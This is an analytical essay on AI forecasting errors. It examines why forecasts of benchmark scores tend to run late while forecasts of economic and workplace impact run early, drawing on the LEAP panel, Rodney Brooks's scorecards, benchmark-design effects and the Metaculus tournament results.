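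Erdil also thinks forecasters should look at the tasks AI cannot yet do, but he expects those who don't to predict AI's impact too late. His main example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models can affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and automating 23% of those would be worth the cost, so AI changes 4.6% of tasks. AI saves 30% of the labour cost of each of these tasks, and labour is half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by 15% and productivity rises by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

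Erdil finds this result reasonable if the technology is just better language models. But the 20% is the share that current models can affect, and the result is proportional to it. If new abilities raised the share to 60%, the result would be 2.4%. He thinks forecasters should expect new abilities because AI has gained them before. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, and it did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

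For tasks that AI cannot do at all, there is no trend to extrapolate, so Erdil starts from the human brain. He estimates that developers already have the computing power and, for most tasks, the data that a brain uses over thirty years, and lack only an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one will take a total amount of computation somewhere between what developers have already spent and 10^45 operations, his upper limit on what evolution could have used, with every power of ten equally likely. If they have spent 10^30 and multiply that by a thousand by 2030, they will cover 3 of the 15 remaining powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true chance should be significantly above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The estimate depends heavily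 on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, for which he has no direct evidence.

Erdil's argument and the capability explanation are compatible because they concern different mistakes. Forecasters who think a test score shows that the missing abilities have arrived will predict impact too early, while those who assume AI will continue to lack the abilities it lacks today will predict it too late. The capability explanation therefore accounts for early impact forecasts only if most of the people who made them made the first mistake.

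### What the explanation implies for new forecasts

The capability explanation implies that forecasters will overpredict scores on messy tests but not the effects of AI on well-specified work. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* supports this distinction. It reports that when the instructions are very precise, AI seems able to do some software tasks that take people weeks, so length alone evidently doesn't make work hard for AI.

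Others accept that messy work is harder but doubt that AI will improve at it more slowly. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that a "messiness tax" may divide the length of task that models can handle by a fixed number without changing its growth rate. Thomas Kwa of METR, who commented on Ho's email essay, also expected economically realistic tests to be harder by a constant factor, with AI improving on them at similar rates. However, he had found that rates of improvement differed greatly between fields.

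A constant factor amounts to a fixed delay. If messy tasks cut the time horizon by a factor of k, AI reaches a given horizon on them later by

delay = doubling time × log₂ k.

Ho reports that horizons for work on a computer screen, with mouse and windows, were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but also doubled about twice a year. Closing that gap takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about three years. A forecaster who ignored the gap would therefore predict capabilities about three years too early. But one who took poor results on messy work as a sign of slow progress would predict them too late, by a margin that grew each year. If the gap is constant, messy tests give no general reason to expect overprediction, and the direction of the error depends on whether forecasters allow for the gap and estimate its size correctly.

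The implication for well-specified work is harder to check. AI companies' surprisingly high revenue would be consistent with it if customers were mainly paying for help with programming, but Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey doesn't divide the total by type of work. Understanding AI makes a forecast that is easier to check. On GDPval, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, the best score rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in about a year. The article nevertheless argues that AI agents probably won't overrun finance, law, social work, architecture or mechanical engineering in 2027, because training can't reproduce the people those professions deal with. The argument will have failed if one of those professions changes as much in 2027 as programming did in 2026.

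### Measuring the missing ability

After any failed forecast, a defender of the capability explanation can say that AI lacked the necessary ability. If AI later spreads through the profession, the defender can say that it has gained the ability, and otherwise that it still lacks it. An explanation used this way fits any outcome, so it can't be used to predict one.

Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring the ability directly, without looking at adoption, and preferably before the forecast's deadline. In 2025 Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* examined a range of desk jobs for abilities that AI systems of the time lacked. In July 2026 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the claim that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. They gave leading agents assignments from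 working professionals, and the agents completed about one in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. If mass replacement does not happen by the end of 2027, researchers can use this earlier evidence to explain why, instead of inferring a missing ability from the failed forecast.

Expert review of finished work is another way to measure it. For Epoch AI, Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own job and asked whether he would use the results. One agent rebuilt the web page for a complex economic model, but many of the page's predictions were far from the original's. Another wrote a newsletter article from supplied data, but the article still had so many small errors after he had made about forty comments that he would rather have started again. A third copied an article from one website to another and made up the footnotes. In early 2026 he gave AI an even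 chance of managing the web page by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the newsletter article by about the end of 2028. These forecasts are one person's informed opinion, and he spent no more than an hour on each task and knew that he was judging a machine. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Kelly Hong tried six newer models on real work at the same organisation. None of them, including the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capability, met its standard for an employee.

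In both trials somebody was willing to use the AI, and no regulator or purchasing department blocked it. The results therefore show that a lack of ability can be enough to prevent replacement. If the AI had been able to do the work, later obstacles such as regulation and purchasing might still have delayed replacement, so the trials leave open whether it would have come on time. Testing this would require following tasks on which AI has already passed expert review and checking whether forecasts still predicted adoption too early.

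It can also be hard to tell whether a system lacks an ability or is held back by something outside it. Ho's email assistant would do better if it had a record of his conversations, but his colleagues might object to being recorded. In one of the tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, models had to edit images without Photoshop because it doesn't run on the test's operating system. Before attributing such a failure to a lack of ability, a researcher should give the system the files, tools and background that a new employee would get, and have experts compare the results without knowing who produced them. If the system still fails, the forecaster was wrong about what AI could do. If it succeeds, the forecaster may have been right about the ability but overlooked that someone has to provide the access.

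## Who forecasts test scores and who forecasts impact

In both explanations so far, the error comes from what was forecast, but the best-known forecasts of test scores and of impact also come from different people. Forecasts of scores come mostly from tournaments and expert panels, whose members give probabilities that an organiser later compares with the result. The best-known impact forecasts come from executives, famous researchers and consultancies, who name a single date in a speech, interview or report.

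This difference alone could produce the pattern. Suppose cautious people expect every advance in AI three years too late, and bold people three years too early. If tournaments recruit the cautious people to forecast test scores, and conferences invite the bold ones to talk about jobs, forecasts of scores will be too late and forecasts of impact too early. The pattern would reverse if the two groups swapped topics.

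### A contest entry and a keynote speech

Consider a contest forecaster who believes that an AI system has a 30% chance of passing an accountancy exam by next year. A common scoring rule charges her the square of the gap between her stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the system passes and 0 if it fails. If she states 30%, her expected penalty is

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

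If she states 90% to attract attention, her expected penalty rises to 0.57. The penalty is lowest when she states her true belief. Nobody scores a speaker this way when he tells a conference that AI will replace accountants within five years. People will remember that he saw it coming if he is right, but few of them will check whether he was wrong.

The form of the answer can also change the date. Suppose both of them believe that an event has a 10% chance of happening each year until it does. The most likely single year is the first, because the event can only happen in a later year if it has not happened already. But the chance that it has happened does not reach 50% until the seventh year, and the average wait is ten years. A speaker who gives the most likely year could honestly say "next year", while the contest forecaster would enter a median seven years away. Anyone comparing the two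 dates would think the speaker was more optimistic, even though both hold the same beliefs about the event.

The two groups of forecasters also usually know different things. Many contest forecasters are generalists who judge how often events of a certain kind happen but may not follow AI research closely. If progress speeds up, forecasts based on past rates of change will predict advances too late. Gans's point about Hinton is that a famous AI researcher knows the technology but may know little about the profession he expects it to replace. If he overlooks most of a radiologist's duties, he will predict that replacement too early. If these gaps in knowledge cause the errors, AI researchers should forecast test scores better than economists do, but employment less well.

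### What an early date is worth

An executive who is raising money has a reason to name an early date. If investors discount future income by 10% a year, a start-up's income is worth about 2.6 times (1.1^10) as much today if customers adopt its product in five years instead of fifteen. This can bias what the public hears even if executives are sincere, because investors may prefer to fund people who believe in early dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some people who make the grandest claims have an eye on marketing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

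Commercial interest can affect forecasts of both test scores and impact, though. A company that sells AI gains from high expectations of what its systems will be able to do and how they will affect the economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a forecast about ability in January 2025, when he predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. A company that fears regulation or public anger also has a reason to play down job losses. The heads of AI companies see models before outsiders do, so some of their confidence may come from knowledge rather than commercial interest.

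The deadlines for some of their boldest impact forecasts have not passed. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period runs to May 2030, so nobody can yet say the forecast was too early, however unlikely it looks.

### Which forecasts people remember

The selection of forecasters starts before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose ten specialists forecast when AI will do half of all accounting work. Their dates are spaced two years apart, from 2031 to 2049, and the event happens in 2040, their average. A conference that wants an exciting speaker invites the one who said 2031. The audience hears a forecast nine years too early, although the specialists as a group were unbiased.

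After the deadline, forecasts are selected again when people decide which ones to retell. Suppose that of 100 forecasts about jobs, 20 turn out far too early, 60 about right and 20 far too late. Journalists retell ten of the early ones, because a profession that was supposed to vanish but is still hiring makes a good story, and only three of the accurate ones and two of the late ones. Ten of the 15 forecasts that readers see are then early, although only a fifth of all the forecasts were. With test scores, the better story is often that AI beat an expert's low estimate. Selective retelling could therefore exaggerate both how often forecasts of impact are too early and how often forecasts of test scores are too low.

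Publishing a complete list of predictions in advance avoids this problem, but the predictions still need fair scoring. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, or 94%. His next list includes predictions that AI will not match general human intelligence in 2026 or 2027 and that household robots will be "all demo and very little product". Most large changes don't happen in any given year. If each had a 5% chance, someone who knew nothing about AI and always answered no would be right 95% of the time. A count of correct answers therefore doesn't show how much skill the predictions took.

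### The same questions for everyone

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has put the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three rounds. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament on world politics rather than AI.

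The panel's answers hardly show the split many people expect between economists sceptical about AI and enthusiastic staff at AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of professions on every question where one direction clearly meant more progress, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold it used. The extra dozen or so are weak evidence of differences between professions, because the same people answered all the questions. However, the comparison could also have missed modest differences, because most of the groups have only about 70 members, who disagree widely among themselves. Economists and machine-learning experts also erred in the same direction when they forecast the result of a trial of AI tools with software developers.

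Experts and superforecasters differ somewhat more. In the first three rounds, the Forecasting Research Institute could not tell the two groups apart on 69% of forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. The public usually expected less progress than the experts did. The table gives typical answers from those rounds and from the eighth. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that later round.

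| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asked in 2025** | | | |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| **Asked in April–May 2026** | | | |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
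| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Impact on society by 2040, where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts did, yet they expected slightly less impact on society. They were also far more cautious than the experts about driverless cars and far less cautious about drugs. So the simple model in which people are cautious or bold about everything describes these two groups poorly. It fits the public better, since they expected less or slower progress than the experts in every row.

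The fourth row already has a partial result. The longest task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That figure already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was less than half an hour below the other two groups' forecasts, with more than seven months to go. All three groups gave nearly the same forecast, so the choice of forecaster explains little of this error.

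The leaders of AI companies forecast differently from all of these groups. The panel's median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% that past trends implied. In August 2025 a social media user wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, and Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, replied that the estimate was about right. Since the panel's industry members answered much as its economists did, working in the industry does not by itself lead people to forecasts like Musk's. Running a company might, because leaders need to attract investors or have better information. Or the public may hear most from the leaders with the boldest forecasts. The panel's results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the leaders did not answer its questions in the same form.

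### The dispute over the scenario question

To compare its experts with company leaders, the institute also used a question about three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outperforms every human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. Following up another user's criticism, the Effective Altruism Forum blogger titotal pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress.

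The two numbers can differ a good deal. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

That is her best answer because the researchers score squared error. If they scored absolute error, her best answer would be 20%. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question. The 23% may therefore mix answers to several questions.

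The researchers replied that only forecasts of the panel's votes can be scored, because votes can be counted, while people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. They corrected the wording in their white paper and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and said that the problem does not affect their main findings. titotal agreed that the rest of the results stand, but would have asked for the probability directly and added a question about votes for scoring. A commenter on the post also objected that even the "slow" scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, which the commenter considered very unlikely by 2030. People who choose among three ambitious scenarios may give higher answers than they would unprompted.

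In a separate survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues did ask for the probability directly. The average economist gave the rapid scenario 14%. This is lower than the panel's 23%, as titotal's arithmetic would suggest, but the wording may not explain the difference, because different people answered at a different time. The lowest scenario again included dishwasher robots, so the commenter's objection applies here too.

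The same survey is more useful for comparing groups, because everyone in it forecast both AI's abilities and the economy. Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61%, AI experts 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59%. The median member of every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, while government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% over the medium run. To explain why they did not expect faster growth, economists cited the decades that electricity took to raise productivity, ageing populations, and shortages of energy and chips. The familiar pattern would repeat only if AI advanced faster than these groups expect and the economy grew more slowly. Growth alone would be a poor test, since a war or a recession could lower it regardless of AI.

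So a journalist who replaced a typical AI expert with a typical economist would get nearly the same forecast, though replacing one individual with another could change it a great deal. A quarter of LEAP's experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of new-drug sales in 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less. Across the panel's questions, disagreement between individuals accounted for 51% of the total variation in the forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the other 49%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The forecaster explanation could therefore still be right even though the professions make similar forecasts, but only if it is based on which individuals the public hears from.

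### A sceptic's dates

If impact forecasts are too early because forecasters want to promote AI, a sceptic's forecasts should not be too early. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked on AI since 1976, published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and spaceflight on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every January since. He does not sell driverless cars, and he calls some of the excitement about humanoid robots delusional. But he has a commercial interest in robotics, because his company Robust.AI supplies wheeled robots to warehouses and factories.

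Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that his predictions held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He had expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by about 2025. Chatbots became fluent, but in his judgment they still lacked the memory. He had predicted that the first laboratory demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house would come in 2025 or later, and nobody had shown anything close to it. He had thought that electric cars might make up 30% of American car sales from 2027, but their share was below 8.5% in the first three quarters of 2025.

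Electric cars were not held back by a missing AI ability. Buyers could already get one, and adoption still fell far short of what a cautious forecaster thought possible. By contrast, no machine could do the parcel robot's job, even in a laboratory. Brooks's list therefore contains one early expectation that fits the target explanation and another that fits the capability explanation. He had also warned that research, hype, deployment and economic change move at different speeds, so he knew about the delay that other forecasters are accused of forgetting.

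Most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens sooner, and it remains correct if it happens decades later or never. On his scorecard, the electric car prediction will count as accurate. The evidence that he was too optimistic is mostly his own account of what he had expected. A sceptic loses little by admitting to optimism, since it supports his view that technology is harder than people think.

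His clearest possible miss was in the other direction, because he expected progress to be too slow. In 2018 he wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one. He does not fully count it, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck, and he puts such cases in a separate category called "hemming and hawing". Yet in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks agrees to count taxis with remote helpers towards another prediction, about services in 50 cities. By that standard, the first service arrived eight years before his date, while his prediction that 50 cities would have to wait until at least 2028 looks safe. This fits Cotra's distinction between the fastest mover and the most cautious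 adopter, since one company can launch a first service in one city, but reaching 50 cities requires a long expansion.

Brooks also keeps a list of 20 predictions about driverless cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true by his strict definition. He chose the list himself, so it is not a fair sample of what executives said. Still, they promised driverless cars years before Brooks thought possible. Commercial interest may partly explain why their dates were so early, but it can't be the only reason people expect deployment too soon, because Brooks had no driverless cars to sell and thinks he was too optimistic as well.

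### What the same person would have to forecast

The forecaster explanation could explain much of the famous early forecasts about jobs. These forecasts are few, they come from unusually confident people, and many are still famous because they failed. It explains the late forecasts of test scores much less well. Contest organisers publish the whole list of questions, and forecasters lose points or money if they are too cautious. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, experts, superforecasters and the public all gave similar low estimates for the end of the year.

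A proper test needs people who forecast both test scores and impacts, in the same format and under the same scoring rule, on questions that have since resolved. For each person, an analyst could then calculate

difference = average outcome percentile on scores − average outcome percentile on impacts.

A cautious forecaster might have averages of 75 and 45 on the two kinds of question, and a bold one 55 and 25. The cautious one is 20 points higher on both, but the difference between the two averages is 30 for each forecaster, because subtraction removes any caution or boldness that a person applies equally to every question. If these differences average close to zero across forecasters, the pattern came from who was forecasting. If they stay near 30, it came from something else, such as the targets, the abilities they involve or the way the questions were written. Tournaments that publish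 accuracy by group can provide some of this evidence if each group answered both kinds of question.

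## How the questions themselves can produce the pattern

A forecaster could understand AI tests and workplaces equally well, answer questions about both under the same scoring rule, and still underestimate test scores and overestimate real-world impacts. This can happen because the two kinds of question are usually built differently.

### The best system and the average user

Contest questions about tests usually ask for a record, while questions about adoption usually ask for an average over thousands of firms. Suppose 20 AI systems score around 50 on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and their scores follow a normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how many standard deviations the highest of n independent scores lies above the mean,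 on average:

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4.

For 20 systems this is 1.87, so the expected best score is 50 + 18.7, or about 69. A forecaster who pictures a typical system and answers 50 will be almost 19 points too low, even though 50 is the correct score for a typical system.

She can make the opposite mistake about adoption. If law firms use AI in 30% of their working hours on average, again with a standard deviation of 10 points, then among 20 firms the one that uses AI most will use it in about 49% of its hours. Journalists write about that firm. If she assumes it is typical, her forecast will be 19 points too high. The same arithmetic that made her expect the score too late would then make her expect the impact too early.

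In real contests the effect on score forecasts is probably smaller, because organisers often tell forecasters the current record. Forecasters who start from the record have already allowed for the gap between the best system and a typical one, but they may still overlook growth in the number of systems. Going from 20 systems to 100 raises the expected best score from 69 to 75, even if the typical system doesn't improve. The increase is smaller if the new systems are near-copies of existing ones.

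Luck also raises records on small tests, such as the 15-item set from LiveCodeBench Pro. If 20 systems each had an independent 30% chance of getting each item right, one system's score would have a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 15), or about 12 points, and the best of the 20 scores would be around 52%.

A study could remove this difference by asking for the median score of the newest models from 20 named developers, alongside the median firm's use of AI. If forecasts of the median score were accurate while forecasts of the record were late, the wording of the questions would explain the error. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) still forecasts the record but fits its trend only to past frontier models, so typical systems don't affect the result.

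### Tests that exist because progress looked possible

People who build benchmarks look for tasks that AI fails but might soon manage. The programmer ezyang (2025) adds a task to his personal benchmark only if a leading model has failed it and he thinks a model ought to be able to do it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models initially score 0.1% to 10% on a new test, and considers a test already obsolete if they start at 80%.

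Researchers lose interest in a test once models have solved it. Wei recalls in *Successful language model evals* that scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks, approached the maximum so quickly that people stopped using them. The record of a typical benchmark therefore covers mostly the rise in scores, and omits the years when the task looked hopeless and the flat years after models mastered it. A forecaster who relies on her general sense of how fast technology improves will then predict too low a score. Employment statistics are not selected this way, because governments count radiologists whether or not AI affects their number.

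Filtering the questions can make the rise steeper still. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, the organisers rejected any question that leading models answered correctly (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 gives an example of the effect. Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 candidate questions correctly and the designers keep only the 300 it missed. That model scores zero on the finished test, while a second model that is no better overall, but makes its mistakes independently, would score 70%.

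Real models tend to fail the same questions, as shash42 acknowledges. Suppose 200 of the 300 questions are beyond every current model and the first model missed the other 100 by bad luck. Both models answer questions of that easier kind correctly seven times out of eight, so the second would answer about 88 of the 100 and score 29% overall. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first model's zero would expect scores to rise later than they did, even though AI had made no progress. The distortion shrinks once the forecaster can see results from models that the designers did not use to filter the questions.

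A filter can also fail against stronger models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes multiple-choice legal questions screened with Claude Haiku 4.5 to remove any that a model could answer from the options alone. GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of the remaining questions correctly when shown only the options. Most of the 11 models in the study got their options-only scores by favouring certain answer positions. If options-only scores keep rising with ability, which is only a conjecture in the paper, test scores will partly reflect shortcuts that forecasters had assumed the filter removed.

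How common fast-rising test scores appear to be depends on which tests are counted. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) lists five tests whose scores rose steeply, but it picked them to illustrate the usual life cycle of a test. One is GPQA, a set of science questions on which the best score rose from 38.8% in 2023 to 79.7% by early 2025. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a reasoning test as solved at 80% and finds that nearly all the unsolved ones are recent. Models could eventually be solving the old tests, or developers could be dropping results on old tests that models keep failing.

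Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found less difference between old and new benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the scores of the top five models are too close to tell apart. By that measure, 29 of their 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% for those over five, a difference that chance could explain. However, their sample favours benchmarks that developers still use, and their index can count a benchmark as saturated when all the leading models get the same low score.

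Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Someone writing contest questions this year can't use the tests that models solved last year, so the tests on which scores rose fastest are already excluded, while some older tests with slow progress remain. Neither *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* nor Akhtar and colleagues compare their benchmarks with forecasts, so the net effect on forecasting errors is unknown. To measure it, researchers could draw tests at random from a list fixed in advance, including obscure ones, and run new models on them until the deadline, even if everyone else had stopped using them.

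### Ceilings and S-shaped curves

A percentage score can't exceed 100, and it often follows an S-shaped path, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. In the simplest version, called a logistic curve, the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor. The table starts at 5% and multiplies the odds by four each year. Each one-year-ahead forecast adds the previous year's gain to the latest score.

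| Year | Actual score | Straight-line forecast | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | | |
| 1 | 17% | | |
| 2 | 46% | 30% | 16 points too low |
| 3 | 77% | 74% | 3 points too low |
| 4 | 93% | 109% | Too high, and impossible |
| 5 | 98% | 109% | Too high, and impossible |

When scores follow an S-curve, a straight-line forecast predicts gains too late while the curve is steepening and too early once it flattens. Some forecasters also ignore the maximum possible score. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed, a few predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the theoretical maximums for its seven tasks. Knowing about the S-curve doesn't always prevent overestimates, since some forecasters whose predictions for SWE-bench Verified were too high had cited the steep part of the curve.

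The share of firms using AI can't exceed 100% either, and it may also follow an S-curve. A straight-line forecast made early in adoption would then be late. S-curves can therefore produce late forecasts of scores, but they produce early forecasts of adoption only if people expect a steeper curve than the real one or extrapolate from a point near the top.

A test's real maximum score may also be below 100%. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect solver will score about 85%, and a forecast of 95% will be too high. If the organisers then correct the answers, scores rise and earlier forecasts look too low. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the original Humanity's Last Exam and 48.2% on the revised version in *HLE-Verified* (2026). *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports flaws in all six physics benchmarks its experts audited. On the sound questions from one of them,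 GPT-5.6 Sol averaged over 87%, compared with a published score of 32% for the whole test. The audit covered only part of that test, so the corrected score for the whole test is unknown.

One way around the ceiling is to forecast a quantity that has none. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and tests on a common scale using

score = σ(steepness × (model's ability − test's difficulty)),

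where σ is a logistic curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Ability has no upper limit, so a forecaster can extend its trend and convert the result back into a score. A simpler remedy is to pair tests and adoption measures that start at the same height, such as a test with a record of 20% and a tool that 20% of firms use.

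Neither remedy helps a forecaster predict when progress itself will slow. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers note that the early part of a logistic curve looks very much like exponential growth, and they consider it essentially impossible to predict a plateau before the data start to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) nevertheless fits an S-shaped model to METR's time horizons and predicts a plateau in the near future. The paper came out in February, but the plateau had not arrived by May, when METR's record time horizon for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time doubled.

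### Short and long horizons

Contest questions about scores often run for one to three years, while famous predictions about jobs, such as Hinton's, run for five to ten. A longer horizon makes the same mistake larger, but it doesn't determine whether the forecast is too high or too low. Suppose a forecaster expects the number of AI users to double every year, but it grows by only half each year. Her forecast is 1.8 times the actual number after two years and 18 times after ten. If she had expected growth of a half and the number had doubled, her forecast would have been too low by the same factors.

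Forecasts that are too early can be proved wrong sooner than forecasts that are too late. Suppose ten people predict when AI will do half of all radiologists' work, and their dates are 2021, 2023 and so on up to 2039. The event happens in 2030, which is also the average of their dates. By the end of 2030, five of the forecasts will have proved too early and five too late. But in 2026, only the dates 2021, 2023 and 2025 have passed, and all three were too early. Nobody can show that a forecast was too late until the event happens, so until then every forecast that can be scored will be too early, even if the group as a whole was unbiased.

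Questions about a value on a fixed date avoid this problem, because they resolve whatever happens. A study should use questions about a test score and an adoption rate on the same date, and include every forecast made for that date. So far, such pairs are available only for short horizons. In the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes when the institute analysed the results, and all 38 were short-term.

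There is little research on horizon in AI forecasting, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether it affects the direction of error. Prieto found no relation between horizon and accuracy in the Metaculus data, but accuracy doesn't show the direction of the errors.

### Old baselines and new versions of a test

Forecasters often multiply a starting figure by an expected growth rate, so an outdated starting figure makes the answer wrong too. Suppose a quantity triples every year and the question gives a value that is four months old. By the day of the forecast, the true value is 3^(4/12), or 1.44, times the given one. A forecaster who triples the given value to predict the value a year later will be 31% too low, even though her growth rate is exactly right. The 2025 survey had this problem with AI companies' revenue, because it gave a figure from August instead of December.

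Stale baselines lead forecasters to predict dates that are too late for anything that is growing, including adoption and revenue, so they can't explain why the dates predicted for real-world impact are too early. Organisers can prevent the error by dating every baseline and updating it on the day they collect forecasts.

The test may change before the deadline. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the seven systems in his sample that METR had measured with both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time horizon. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Someone who correctly predicted an eightfold rise on the old version would therefore seem to have underestimated progress on the new one, which would show about a twelvefold rise. The estimate is rough because it uses only seven systems, and the 95% interval for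 a doubling runs from 2.0 to 2.6 times.

Costa recommends that a forecast name the version of the test, the tools the model may use and its computing budget. He also asks forecasters to test their method on past data, using rules set beforehand. Even then, many apparently separate results may share the same flaw. Of the 71 quantitative findings in his audit, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. Similarly, a tournament with ten questions about METR's figures would provide far fewer than ten independent tests of whether forecasters expect progress later than it happens.

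## What happened when the same people forecast both

If forecasters erred only because they were too bold or too cautious, each group would err in the same direction on test scores and real-world impacts. Five projects have produced enough results for a partial check: a tournament on Metaculus, a survey by the website AI Digest, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the same institute's expert panel, and the scenario *AI 2027*, whose authors have graded their own predictions. Nobody designed them to compare errors on scores with errors on impacts, so the comparisons are rough.

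### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy (2023), the foundation that commissioned the Metaculus questions in 2019, published Prieto's analysis of the 69 out of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters competed for prize money, and Prieto scored the site's combined forecast at the time each question closed.

Prieto used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the outcome percentiles were evenly spread. The test measures the largest gap between the share of percentiles that fall below a given value and the share expected if they were evenly spread. With 69 questions, a gap of more than about 16 percentage points (1.36/√69) would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He found no significant difference.

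A pooled test can give this result even when both halves of the data are badly biased. Suppose half the questions are about test scores, with outcome percentiles spread evenly from 40 to 100, and half are about impacts, with percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 60. Then none of the score outcomes and two thirds of the impact outcomes fall below the 40th percentile, which is a third of all outcomes. An unbiased forecaster would have 40% below that point, so the difference is only about 7 points. Within each half, the largest difference would be 40 points.

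Prieto's breakdown by subject found that forecasts were too late for benchmark scores, too early for computing power and paper counts, and not clearly biased for economic indicators. In a regression, the percentiles for economic indicators were still significantly lower than those for benchmarks, although the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages overlapped by two points. The evidence that errors differed between benchmarks and economic indicators is therefore stronger than the evidence that forecasters were too optimistic about economic indicators.

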